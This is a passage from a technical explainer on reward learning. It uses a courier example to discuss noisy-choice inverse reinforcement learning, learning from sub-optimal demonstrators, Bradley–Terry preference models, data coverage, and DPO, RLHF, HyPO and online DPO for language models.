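| 5 | −10 | 9,933 | 67 | $2\times10^{-18}$ |

Lowering the value of the tracks from −10 to −20 changes almost nothing that anyone could observe. At $\kappa = 1$, the log has no crossings 72 percent of the time if the tracks are worth −10, and practically always if they are worth −20. We would need about 30,000 visits to expect a single crossing at −10 and about 660 million at −20.

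A log without crossings still contains some information. If the chance of crossing were above 3 in 10,000, a log of 10,000 deliveries would include at least one crossing about 95 percent of the time. So we can conclude that the tracks are at least 7.8 points worse than the path for the courier with $\kappa = 1$, but only that they are at least 1.6 points worse for the courier with $\kappa = 5$. In general, $n$ deliveries can establish a gap of up to about $\ln(n/3)/\kappa$, so doubling that gap requires roughly squaring the number of deliveries.

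If we know $\kappa$, we can estimate the value of the lawn to within about 0.05 points from either courier's log. The courier with $\kappa = 5$ takes the lawn only 67 times, but each of those choices is more informative because there is less noise. However, the more reliable people are, the less their records reveal about how bad the worst acts are. To estimate the value of the tracks, we need a courier like the one in the top row, whose log would give it to within about 0.4 points, but only after 693 collisions.

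This is consistent with the theorem that an anchor action makes every reward recoverable, because the theorem assumes that we know the choice probabilities exactly, and 10,000 deliveries are too few to estimate a probability of 0.00003. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) try to recover rewards only in states that the expert reaches, and they add in a footnote that every action there has a probability above zero. They also show formally that imitation, which doesn't need the reward, is an easier problem.

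Mild harms can provide evidence about severe ones if they share a feature. If a courier sometimes brushes against a fence, the log contains some evidence of how bad collisions are, and a linear model would extend that estimate to trains. But this treats being hit by a train as equivalent to brushing against a fence many times, and we can't check that assumption from the log.

### Errors that don't fit the model

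All these calculations assume that people err in the way the model describes. A good fit doesn't show that they do because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out, any behavior in which every action has some probability fits the model perfectly under some reward. At $\kappa = 1$, the model fits the original log of 9,500 path deliveries and 500 over the lawn if the lawn is 2.9 points worse than the path for the courier. But the same log could come from an expert who always took the path and a trainee who always took the lawn, as in the last section. In that case neither was noisy, and the 2.9 reflects only how many shifts each worked.

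The shape of the noise matters too, especially for rare acts. When the path is the only alternative, replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise of the same variance raises the chance of choosing the lawn only from 27 to 29 percent, but cuts the chance of choosing the tracks from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 57 million. A learner that still assumed Gumbel noise would value the lawn at −0.9, which is nearly right, but the tracks at −17.9 instead of −10, even with unlimited data. Everyday choices would give it little evidence of which kind of noise is present.

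The noise level is also unknown. Choices depend only on the product of $\kappa$ and $Q$, so the original log fits a courier with $\kappa = 1$ who values the lawn at −2.9 just as well as one with $\kappa = 2.9$ who values it at −1. It even fits a courier who loves collisions and reliably does the opposite of what they want. If we can rule out that last case and $\kappa$ never changes, we don't need to know $\kappa$ to choose a policy, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best.

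Problems arise when $\kappa$ varies. Suppose a courier has $\kappa = 5$ by day and $\kappa = 1$ when tired at night. A learner that assumes $\kappa = 1$ throughout would infer that the courier dislikes mud five times as much by day as at night.

Psychologists do not treat noise as a constant. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) uses an established model of choices between two options:

$$p(\text{choose } a) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta R + \alpha\,\Delta I + B}{\eta}\right)$$

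Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic curve, $\Delta R$ is the difference between the average rewards the person has seen from the two options, and $\eta$ is the noise. The term $\alpha\,\Delta I$ is a bonus for choosing the option the person knows less about, and $B$ is a preference for one side of the screen. The researchers fit $\alpha$, $B$ and $\eta$ separately for each participant and for short and long versions of the task. A reward learner that used the plain noisy-choice model would count curiosity and a preference for the left side as part of the reward.

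Systematic errors and false beliefs are worse, because they don't average out. *Data for IRL*, a summary of research on what data inverse reinforcement learning needs, describes a cautious person who passes up a risky option that is better on average by their own values. A learner that doesn't account for the caution infers that the safer option has the higher value. Someone else takes a long route because they have never heard of the shortcut, and the learner wrongly infers a reward somewhere along the long route. Similarly, if the railway closed years ago and the courier doesn't know, the learner may infer a strong dislike of tracks, and data from more deliveries would only strengthen that inference.

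The same summary mentions temptation and social norms, which also lead people to act against their values in predictable ways. An addict who takes a drug may care a great deal about long-term health. Because such mistakes are common, a model that treats common behavior as good will infer the opposite of what the person values.

A model of human behavior is unlikely to be exactly right, so *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. If it does, inverse reinforcement learning has a great advantage, because records of behavior are far more plentiful than human judgments. If it doesn't, the author thinks we should probably give up on the approach. The calculation with normal noise suggests that the answer depends on how likely the act is. Using the wrong noise model has a fairly small effect on the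 inferred value of a common lapse, but a large effect when the lapse is nearly impossible.

### When the anchor is wrong

Kang describes the anchor assumption as a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true for explaining behavior at the old crossing. But suppose the employer sets the reward for being in the mud to 0 when it is really −2. The learned reward for stepping onto the lawn is then −1 instead of +1, and the courier would avoid the boardwalk, as in the earlier example.

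A wrong anchor does not distort comparisons between policies as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed, but the discount factor can change unintentionally. For example, Li and colleagues allow for a person who discounts future rewards, but their planner does not discount them.

A courier who gives the second step half weight values the lawn route at 1 − 1 = 0 and takes it as often as the path. If the learner is given the mud's true value of −2, it can recover the lawn's +1 and calculate the route's true total, 1 − 2 = −1. If the mud's value is fixed at 0 instead, the learner rates the lawn route and the path as equally good.

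Even a correct anchor can work poorly if people rarely choose it, because the estimate of its probability will be rough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* replaces the single action with an average over actions, which can draw on more of the data. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply the average reward in each state. This remedy is sensible, but it adds a record of outcomes, so the rewards no longer come from behavior alone.

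### Learning from several imperfect people

An analyst can use knowledge of how good each person is instead of assuming a formula for their mistakes. A racing team, for example, knows roughly how far apart its professionals, test drivers and juniors are in skill. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study a learner that observes one optimal expert and several weaker ones. For each weaker expert $i$, the learner is given an upper limit $\xi_i$ on how much worse that expert does than the optimal one, and it rules out any reward under which the gap would be larger.

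The limit on an expert's total loss also caps how bad each of that expert's mistakes can be. Suppose expert $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_i(a\mid s)$ and visits the state $d_i(s)$ times on average, with later visits discounted. Then, if the optimal expert never takes that action, its loss relative to the optimal expert's choice is at most

$$\frac{\xi_i}{d_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)}$$

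If the trainee always takes the lawn and loses at most 2 points per delivery, the lawn is at most 2 points worse than the path. If the trainee takes the lawn only one time in ten, it could be up to 20 points worse. There is no such limit on how much worse the tracks could be, because the trainee never crosses them.

Poiani and colleagues find that weaker experts are most informative when they act differently from the best expert but do nearly as well. Such people rarely commit the worst acts. Rare mistakes also take many samples to learn from in their setting, because the number needed can grow in inverse proportion to the probability of the weaker experts' rarest action.

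Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop the optimal expert in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Each demonstrator again comes with a limit on how far from optimal they are, and the learner keeps every reward under which all demonstrators are within their limits. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and must shrink it if the new demonstrator's limit is below $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the new demonstrator's behavior that no earlier demonstrator showed and $m$ is the number of distinct state-action pairs already seen. Kim and colleagues also prove that the learner can recover rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator comes close to it, provided that the demonstrators' limits together rule out every reward under which the best policy would do badly.

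Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid world with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew about a single portal and walked past the other 19. They measured the shortfall of the truly best policy under the learned reward, so lower is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for their method and from 0.564 to 0.550 for a learner based on the noisy-choice model.

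The noisy-choice learner fails because it pools the data. With 20 demonstrators, 19 walk past any given portal, so using it looks like a mistake. Kim and colleagues' method only requires that every demonstrator do reasonably well, so it can allow for a portal that only one person uses. Better demonstrators help the noisy-choice learner somewhat. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the noisy-choice learner's shortfall fell from 0.594 to 0.330, while that of Kim and colleagues' method fell from 0.428 to 0.002.

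The same pattern appeared with a language model that had to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. Kim and colleagues checked how often the learned model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one. With their method, this happened 70 percent of the time on average. With the noisy-choice learner, it happened 32 percent of the time, which is worse than the 50 percent that a constant reward would get.

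The method needs to be given the limits, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them when they are unknown. Because a constant reward respects every limit, the learner also needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that remain. It picks the one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy that the analyst knows or assumes to be much worse, so the method already relies on information about bad behavior.

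In these experiments, different demonstrators supply good acts that others missed, such as using a portal or calling the right tool. As before, a shortfall of zero doesn't mean that the reward is correct for the worst acts.

### Can better questions remove the exponential factor?

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes progress on the exponential factor for comparisons. It studies a language model that asks people to compare its responses as it learns. The chance that people prefer one response to another follows the same S-shaped curve as a noisy choice between two options, and the curve is almost flat where the gap in reward is large. If people already prefer a response 99.99 percent of the time, improving it further hardly changes how often they choose it. The guarantees for earlier methods therefore required exponentially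 more comparisons as the range of rewards grew.

The remedy is to compare responses of similar quality, where the curve is steep. The algorithm works in rounds and uses the best model from one round to produce the comparison responses for the next, so new responses are compared with increasingly strong ones. The number of comparisons it needs grows polynomially with the range of rewards, although researchers had suspected that exponential growth might be unavoidable.

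A learner with a log of past behavior can't do this, because it can't choose which options people face. No comparable result seems to exist for recorded choices. The algorithm also moves toward the best responses, so it never needs to measure how bad the worst ones are. Measuring how bad the tracks are would take a series of comparisons in the other direction, each between a route and a slightly worse one.

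Decision times might also help. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model in which a person gathers evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold, so easy choices are fast. The model's choice probabilities follow the usual S-shaped curve. But in such models, when the gap in reward is large, the average decision time falls roughly in inverse proportion to it, which is much slower than exponential decay. A gap of 20 would take about half as long to judge as a gap of 10, although people would make the same choice practically every time. The time it takes to read the question and respond could hide this difference, though. Someone would also have to ask about the tracks directly, because any hesitation by the courier at the crossing is probably between the path and the lawn.

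## What coverage do preference comparisons need?

Comparisons can include acts that nobody would perform, but the data must cover contrasts between options. An answer such as "the path is better than the lawn" is evidence about the difference in value between two options and doesn't show the value of either alone. A dataset can contain every option many times and still lack the necessary contrasts.

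### The Bradley–Terry model

Most research on comparisons uses a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that option $a$ has a reward $r(a)$ and that people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For two options, this is the noisy-choice model with $\kappa = 1$. A dispatcher who shares the courier's values prefers the path to the lawn in 73 percent of comparisons, because their totals are 1 point apart. The lawn and the tracks are 9 points apart, so the dispatcher prefers the tracks to the lawn in only about 1 in 8,000 comparisons.

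The learner usually fits rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. People can also rank several options at once. The usual model for rankings assumes that people pick the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. OpenAI split such rankings into pairs when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that fitting the pairs still leads to the right rewards, but that fitting whole rankings makes better use of the data.

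The formula contains only the difference $r(a) - r(b)$, so adding 100 points to every route wouldn't change any of the dispatcher's answers. This doesn't matter when the task is to choose among those routes. With language models, people usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the reward for each prompt has its own unknown offset. These comparisons can't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another. That doesn't matter for a model that just answers the prompts it receives, but it might for an assistant whose replies influence what the user asks next, because the assistant is partly choosing among future prompts. Comparisons between options from different situations could determine the offsets, and Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to such comparisons.

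### Covering contrasts

Suppose the dispatcher answers 1,000 questions. Half compare the path with the muddy towpath, and half compare the lawn with the tracks. Each of the four routes makes up a quarter of the routes shown, so always taking any one of them has a coverage ratio of 4. This would be an excellent dataset if it recorded rewards. But it records only comparisons, and no chain of comparisons connects the path to the lawn, so the learner can't tell which of the two is better.

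Shared features don't help here. The path beats the towpath by the penalty for mud, and the lawn beats the tracks by the difference between the penalties for collisions and for mud. The lawn and the tracks both save time, so the value of saving time cancels out. If that value were +5 instead of +1, the lawn would total +3 and be the best route, but the dispatcher's answers would be just as likely as before.

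Zhu and colleagues express this in a formula for rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features, $r(a) = \theta\cdot\phi(a)$. For question $i$, let $x_i$ be the feature vector of one option minus that of the other. The matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^{\top}$$

measures how much the comparisons vary in each direction. With high probability, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ then satisfy

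$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta)} \;\le\; b$$

where $b$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ and contains the exponential factor in the range of rewards that the last section described. Directions that never appear in a comparison don't count in this measure of error. The fit can therefore be excellent by this measure while the weight on saving time is arbitrary.

The pessimistic method assumes the worst weights that satisfy this bound. Because comparisons reveal only differences, it applies this assumption to a policy's lead over some fixed reference. Write $\Delta_\pi$ for the average features of policy $\pi$ minus those of the reference. The lowest lead that the data allow is

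$$\text{score}(\pi) = \hat\theta\cdot\Delta_\pi \;-\; b\,\sqrt{\Delta_\pi^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_\pi}$$

and the learner picks the policy with the highest score. By the same three steps as for recorded rewards, its loss is at most $2b$ times the square root for the best policy. That square root is the coverage term, in the form given by Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It is finite if the comparisons vary in the direction that separates the best policy from the reference. Other directions don't matter, so this is single-policy coverage, but of a contrast.

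Suppose the dispatcher instead answers 500 questions comparing the path with the towpath and 500 comparing the path with the lawn, and the reference is always to take the path. For the lawn, the term under the square root is 2, so the answers determine its lead over the path as precisely as 1,000 / 2 = 500 direct comparisons would. For the boardwalk, which appears in no question, the term is 4, equivalent to 250 direct comparisons. For the tracks, the term is infinite because no question involves a collision.

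The learned policy depends on the choice of reference. In the first dataset, which never links the path to the lawn, a learner stays on the path if the path is its reference. If its reference is the tracks, it ends up on the lawn, because that is the only route the data prove better than the tracks, and more questions of the same kind would never lead it to the path. Zhan and colleagues recommend taking the reference from the recorded behavior. The reference always scores exactly zero, so the learned policy does at least as well as the reference as long as the error bound holds.

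Without pessimism, scarce records can again mislead the learner. Suppose the lawn appears in only one comparison, against the path. The dispatcher has a 27 percent chance of preferring the lawn. If that happens, the fit gives the lawn the highest reward allowed, because that reward makes the observed choice most likely, and a learner that trusts the fit would send every courier over the lawn. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some problems a learner that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average however many comparisons it has, while the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$.

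Zhan and colleagues extend the pessimistic method to rewards that are not weighted sums of features, including neural networks. Their learner keeps every candidate reward that fits the answers nearly as well as the best one does. It then picks the policy whose lead is largest under the candidate least favorable to that policy. The coverage term is a ratio like the one Ye and colleagues use for language models, but it uses errors in reward differences instead of errors in predicted preferences. Finding this policy is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues only sketch a practical approximation.

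### Judging whole courses of action

People often compare complete episodes, such as two deliveries with several decisions each. Suppose that on each delivery, the courier chooses a bridge or a tunnel at each of two crossings. One dispatcher gives a point for every bridge used, and another gives a point for every tunnel. The courier likes variety and always uses one bridge and one tunnel, in either order.

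| Delivery | Total with +1 per bridge | Total with +1 per tunnel | Share in this log | Share if each choice is a separate coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, bridge | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bridge, tunnel | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tunnel, bridge | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tunnel, tunnel | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

Both dispatchers value every delivery in the log at 1 point, so each is equally likely to prefer either delivery in any comparison. Even with unlimited answers, the learner can't tell which dispatcher it is working for. Any policy's totals for the two dispatchers add up to 2, but the best possible total for each is 2, so the learner must fall at least 1 point short with one of them. Yet the log contains bridges and tunnels equally often at each crossing, so the coverage ratio per step is only 2 for every policy.

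Zhan and colleagues use this construction to prove that covering each step is not enough when people compare whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. The same log would be enough if it recorded the reward at each step. They also prove that in the worst case the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger than the ratio per step.

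Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reach a much more favorable result. Their learner needs a finite coverage ratio per step, and only for the best policy. Leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the comparison model, the leading term of its loss is

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}}{n}}$$

where $C_{\pi^*}$ is the ratio per step. The two results don't contradict each other, because Ren and Xie assume that the data come from a policy that looks only at the current state. The courier in the example has to remember the first crossing in order to choose differently at the second. A courier without that memory who uses bridges half the time would produce the shares in the last column of the table. In one pair out of eight, the dispatcher would then compare two bridges with two tunnels, and the answers would soon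 reveal which dispatcher it was.

The general argument comes from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. The danger is that a learned reward is too high at some steps and too low at others, so that the errors cancel in every recorded total. Consider all recorded trajectories that pass through a particular state. If the policy behind the data looks only at the current state, what happened before that state is independent of what happens after it. The variance of the total error is then the variance of the earlier part plus the variance of the later part, so the total can't be steady unless both parts are. Errors that cancel in the recorded totals must therefore be predictable at every commonly visited state, and they also nearly cancel for other policies that visit the same states. Ren and Xie use a sharper version of the resulting inequality. If $g$ is the error in the reward at each step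 and $\mu$ the policy that produced the data, then for any policy $\pi$

$$\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2 \;\le\; H\,C_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big]$$

In the example, confusing the two dispatchers means an error of +1 for each bridge and −1 for each tunnel. If the choices are independent, the squared total error averages 2 in the data, so the right side of the inequality is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The left side is 4 for always using bridges, so the inequality holds. In the log of the courier who likes variety, the right side is 0, so the inequality fails.

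*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* already applied this argument to comparisons, but its bound includes the coverage ratio of the learned policy, which in effect requires all-policy coverage. Ren and Xie remove that requirement with pessimism, but their other assumptions are also substantial. People must judge a trajectory by the sum of its rewards at each step, their answers must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the true reward must be among the candidates. The class of value functions must also satisfy, at least approximately, realizability and a form of Bellman completeness that holds for every candidate reward. Although the ratio for whole trajectories no longer appears, the comparison model can reintroduce an exponential factor. The bound in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* contains $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward, and $V$ grows with the number of steps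 if each step can earn a point.

The assumption about sums is essential. People often care whether a whole task succeeded, as with a proof that a single wrong step invalidates. Ren and Xie study this case for data that record success or failure instead of comparisons. They prove that any learner may need a number of trajectories that grows as $2^H$, even if the best policy's ratio per step is at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound implies that a learner may need about 260,000 trajectories to get within 1/8 of the best policy's success rate. Comparisons are no more informative here, since almost every pair would consist of two failures.

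People's behavior also tends to depend on more than the current situation, because they follow plans and remember what they did earlier. A learner could add the whole history to the state to make the assumption true again, but then hardly any two trajectories would share a state. In the limit, the ratio per step equals the ratio for whole trajectories. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* points out that this happens with language models if each token counts as a step. The state at the last token contains the entire response, so covering that state means covering the response.

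Zhan and colleagues analyze an alternative in which people compare two actions in the same situation, assuming that everything afterward goes as well as possible. The data must then cover the situations that the best policy visits. Across the questions, one of the two actions must cover what the best policy would do, and the other must range over all available actions. The second requirement is easy to meet because whoever writes the questions can include any action. The exponential factor then depends on how much a single action can lower the total reward instead of on the range of total rewards, which helps when no single mistake lowers the total very much. But the person has to foresee the consequences of each action, which is harder than comparing two finished deliveries.

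### Two ways to train a language model on comparisons

For language models, theorists usually treat the whole response as one action. Developers have two main ways to use a fixed set of comparisons, and both start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model fine-tuned on demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning from a learned reward, often called RLHF, has two stages. The first fits a reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. In the second, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to increase

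$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The KL divergence here averages over the model's own responses. The number $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference, and common implementations use values between 0.01 and 0.1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. The policy that maximizes the expression above has a known form,

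$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in a comparison. Any language model therefore implies a reward, and DPO fits this implied reward directly to the comparisons. For a prompt where people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, it minimizes

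$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO needs no new responses during training, so it is simpler and takes less compute. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that the two methods need different coverage when the implied reward is accurate only on average over the responses in the data, which is all that training can achieve in practice. They argue that the methods, which some researchers described as equivalent because both start from the same objective, are equivalent only if the implied reward is right for every response.

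### A response that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of one half each and never produces C, so the comparisons include only A and B. People's answers suggest that A should be twice as likely as B. A policy with probabilities (0.667, 0.333, 0) fits these answers perfectly, but so does one with (0.02, 0.01, 0.97), which gives a response nobody has evaluated 97 percent of the time. The two policies have the same DPO loss because the loss depends only on how far the ratio of A's probability to B's has moved from its value under the reference policy.

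The two policies score differently under the objective with the KL term, because the second has made C infinitely more likely and so receives an infinite penalty. DPO is derived from the same objective, but it never computes the penalty on the model's own responses. Song and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that if the reference policy fails to cover some response, a policy can have an accurate implied reward on the data and still score infinitely badly on the full objective.

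DPO's guarantee therefore needs what Song and colleagues call global coverage. This is all-policy coverage where the data come from the reference policy, so no policy's coverage ratio may exceed some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$. For any response $y$, some policy always gives $y$, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Under this condition, DPO's loss is at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implied reward on responses from the reference policy.

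Reinforcement learning from a learned reward needs the same kind of bound only for policies near the reference. The argument is short. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy does at least as well on the objective as the reference, whose penalty is zero. Its gain in reward, which is at most $2R'$, must therefore cover its penalty, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

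Training can only produce policies within this distance, so the ratio needs to be bounded only for them. The loss is then at most proportional to $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{loc}}$ is the largest ratio among these policies and $\varepsilon$ is now the reward model's error. $C_{\text{loc}}$ never exceeds $C_{\text{glo}}$.

The limit on the scores is essential because a reward model that gave C an infinite score would fail in the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or rescale a reward model's scores, while no such step limits the reward that a DPO policy implies.

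### How near is near the reference?

Song and colleagues warn that $C_{\text{loc}}$ is always finite but can be exponentially large. If a policy has a KL divergence of $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ and gives some response with probability $p$, it can have raised that response's probability by a factor of up to about $e^{\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}/p}$. With a divergence of only 2 and $p = 0.1$, that factor is $e^{20}$, or nearly half a billion.

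Now suppose the reference policy gives C once in a million times, still too rarely for C to appear in a dataset of a few thousand comparisons. The policy (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) then has a KL divergence of about 13.3 and a ratio of 970,000 for C. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the bound on the divergence is 20, so this policy counts as near the reference. $C_{\text{loc}}$ is at least 970,000, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ is a million. Raising $\beta$ to 1 lowers the bound to 2, but $C_{\text{loc}}$ would still be about 180,000.

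In this example, the local guarantee is almost as weak as the global one, but in practice DPO can go wrong more easily than reinforcement learning. The DPO loss is the same for both policies. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the reinforcement learning objective is higher for the second policy only if the reward model scores C about 1.4 points above A and B. That score is a guess, because nobody compared C with anything, but it only has to be moderate to keep the model away from C. With $\beta$ at 0.01, a lead of 0.14 points would be enough for the model to choose C. The next section covers what happens when training searches for responses that the reward model overrates.

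The proof also doesn't show that DPO reaches the second policy. Training starts from the reference policy and adjusts a neural network, so how C's probability changes depends on what C has in common with A and B. DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, which makes other responses more likely. Song and colleagues show that this can be desirable. In their example, the features of three responses lie on a line, with the second halfway between the first and the third, and the reference gives each a probability of one third.

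Suppose that people compare a short answer with a medium one, but never see a long one, and prefer the medium answer. If DPO raises the odds of medium against short by a factor of $e^2$, the features the answers share raise the odds of long against short by a factor of $e^4$. The probabilities of the short, medium and long answers become about 2, 12 and 87 percent, so both answers in the data have become less likely. This is the right result if people like more detail without limit, but a serious mistake if they like medium answers best. The comparisons between short and medium answers would look the same in either case.

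Song and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs data covering more than the best policy, because the penalty allows large ratios. The pessimistic method of Zhan and colleagues has a guarantee when the data cover only the best policy, but nobody can run it exactly on a large language model.

### The hybrid method

If DPO fails because nothing measures how far the model has moved from the reference model on its own responses, an obvious fix is to measure this during training. Song and colleagues do so in hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on recorded comparisons, then draws fresh responses from the current model to estimate its KL divergence from the reference, which it adds to the loss as a penalty. It needs no labels for the fresh responses and no reward model. A model drifting toward (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) would produce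 C in nearly all its fresh responses, and the penalty would push it back toward the reference.

Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
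| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These are averages over three runs. HyPO produced better summaries and stayed closer to the reference, as the theory predicts. It also kept divergence lower when training made five passes over the same data. Its win rates were still lower than those published for PPO, the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from a learned reward. PPO's advantage may come from using the reward model to score fresh responses, in addition to limiting how far they drift.

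The gains were smaller in general conversation, where Song and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to instructions, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0 percent before training, 28.4 percent with DPO and 30.7 percent with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

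A KL penalty discourages unfamiliar responses regardless of their quality. If C were the best possible answer, HyPO would discourage it just as strongly, because its fresh responses show what the model is becoming more likely to say but not whether people would like it.

### Fresh samples with new labels

People can label the fresh responses too. In online DPO, the current model writes pairs of responses, somebody judges them, and the model is updated on the new comparisons before it writes the next batch. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why this can work much better than collecting the same number of comparisons at the start. As the model improves, its responses become more like those of the best policy, so each new batch covers that policy better and makes the next update more accurate.

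The analysis assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and models whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from the reference's own. Let $\rho_k$ be a bound on the distance between the model's weights and the ideal ones after $k$ rounds. Let $C(\rho)$ be the worst coverage ratio, measured in features, of the ideal policy by any model within distance $\rho$. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of features, a round of $n$ comparisons gives

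$$\rho_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(\rho_k)}{n}$$

The ratio can be as large as $e^{2\rho}$. Suppose it is that large and the model starts at a distance of 5, where the ratio is about 22,000. With 22,000 comparisons per round, the distance falls to 1 after the first round, 0.018 after the second and 0.007 after the third. If all 66,000 comparisons came from the original model, the ratio would stay at 22,000 and the distance would be about 0.58. Reaching 0.007 that way would take about 470 million comparisons.

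Kim and colleagues also prove that learners restricted to responses from the original model need at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case to get within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal weights, where $C$ is the ratio at the start. Online DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is the bound on the starting distance. Here $C$ is multiplied by only $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so poor coverage adds fewer comparisons when $\varepsilon$ is small. This may be why fresh judgments did better than a fixed dataset in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

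The first batch still comes from the original model and has to be large enough for the process to start. In the example, with 500 comparisons per round, the formula gives a distance of 6.6 after the first round, which is no improvement on 5. If the original model almost never produces the kind of response people want, more rounds of the same size aren't guaranteed to help. Kim and colleagues suggest larger batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters, with smaller ones in between.

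To avoid the threshold, they also propose drawing half of each batch from the current model and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen so that the comparisons vary in every feature direction. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons needed depends on the number of features instead of on the original model's coverage. The designer must know the relevant features and be able to produce responses that the model would rarely write.

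### Fresh samples without new labels

All of these gains depend on new judgments in every round. In the example with three responses, a model that produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97 would compare C with itself in about 94 percent of its pairs, which provides no information. But about 6 percent of pairs would compare C with A or B, so a few hundred labeled pairs could show whether C is much better or much worse. Without labels, the same pairs would show only that the model now mostly produces C.

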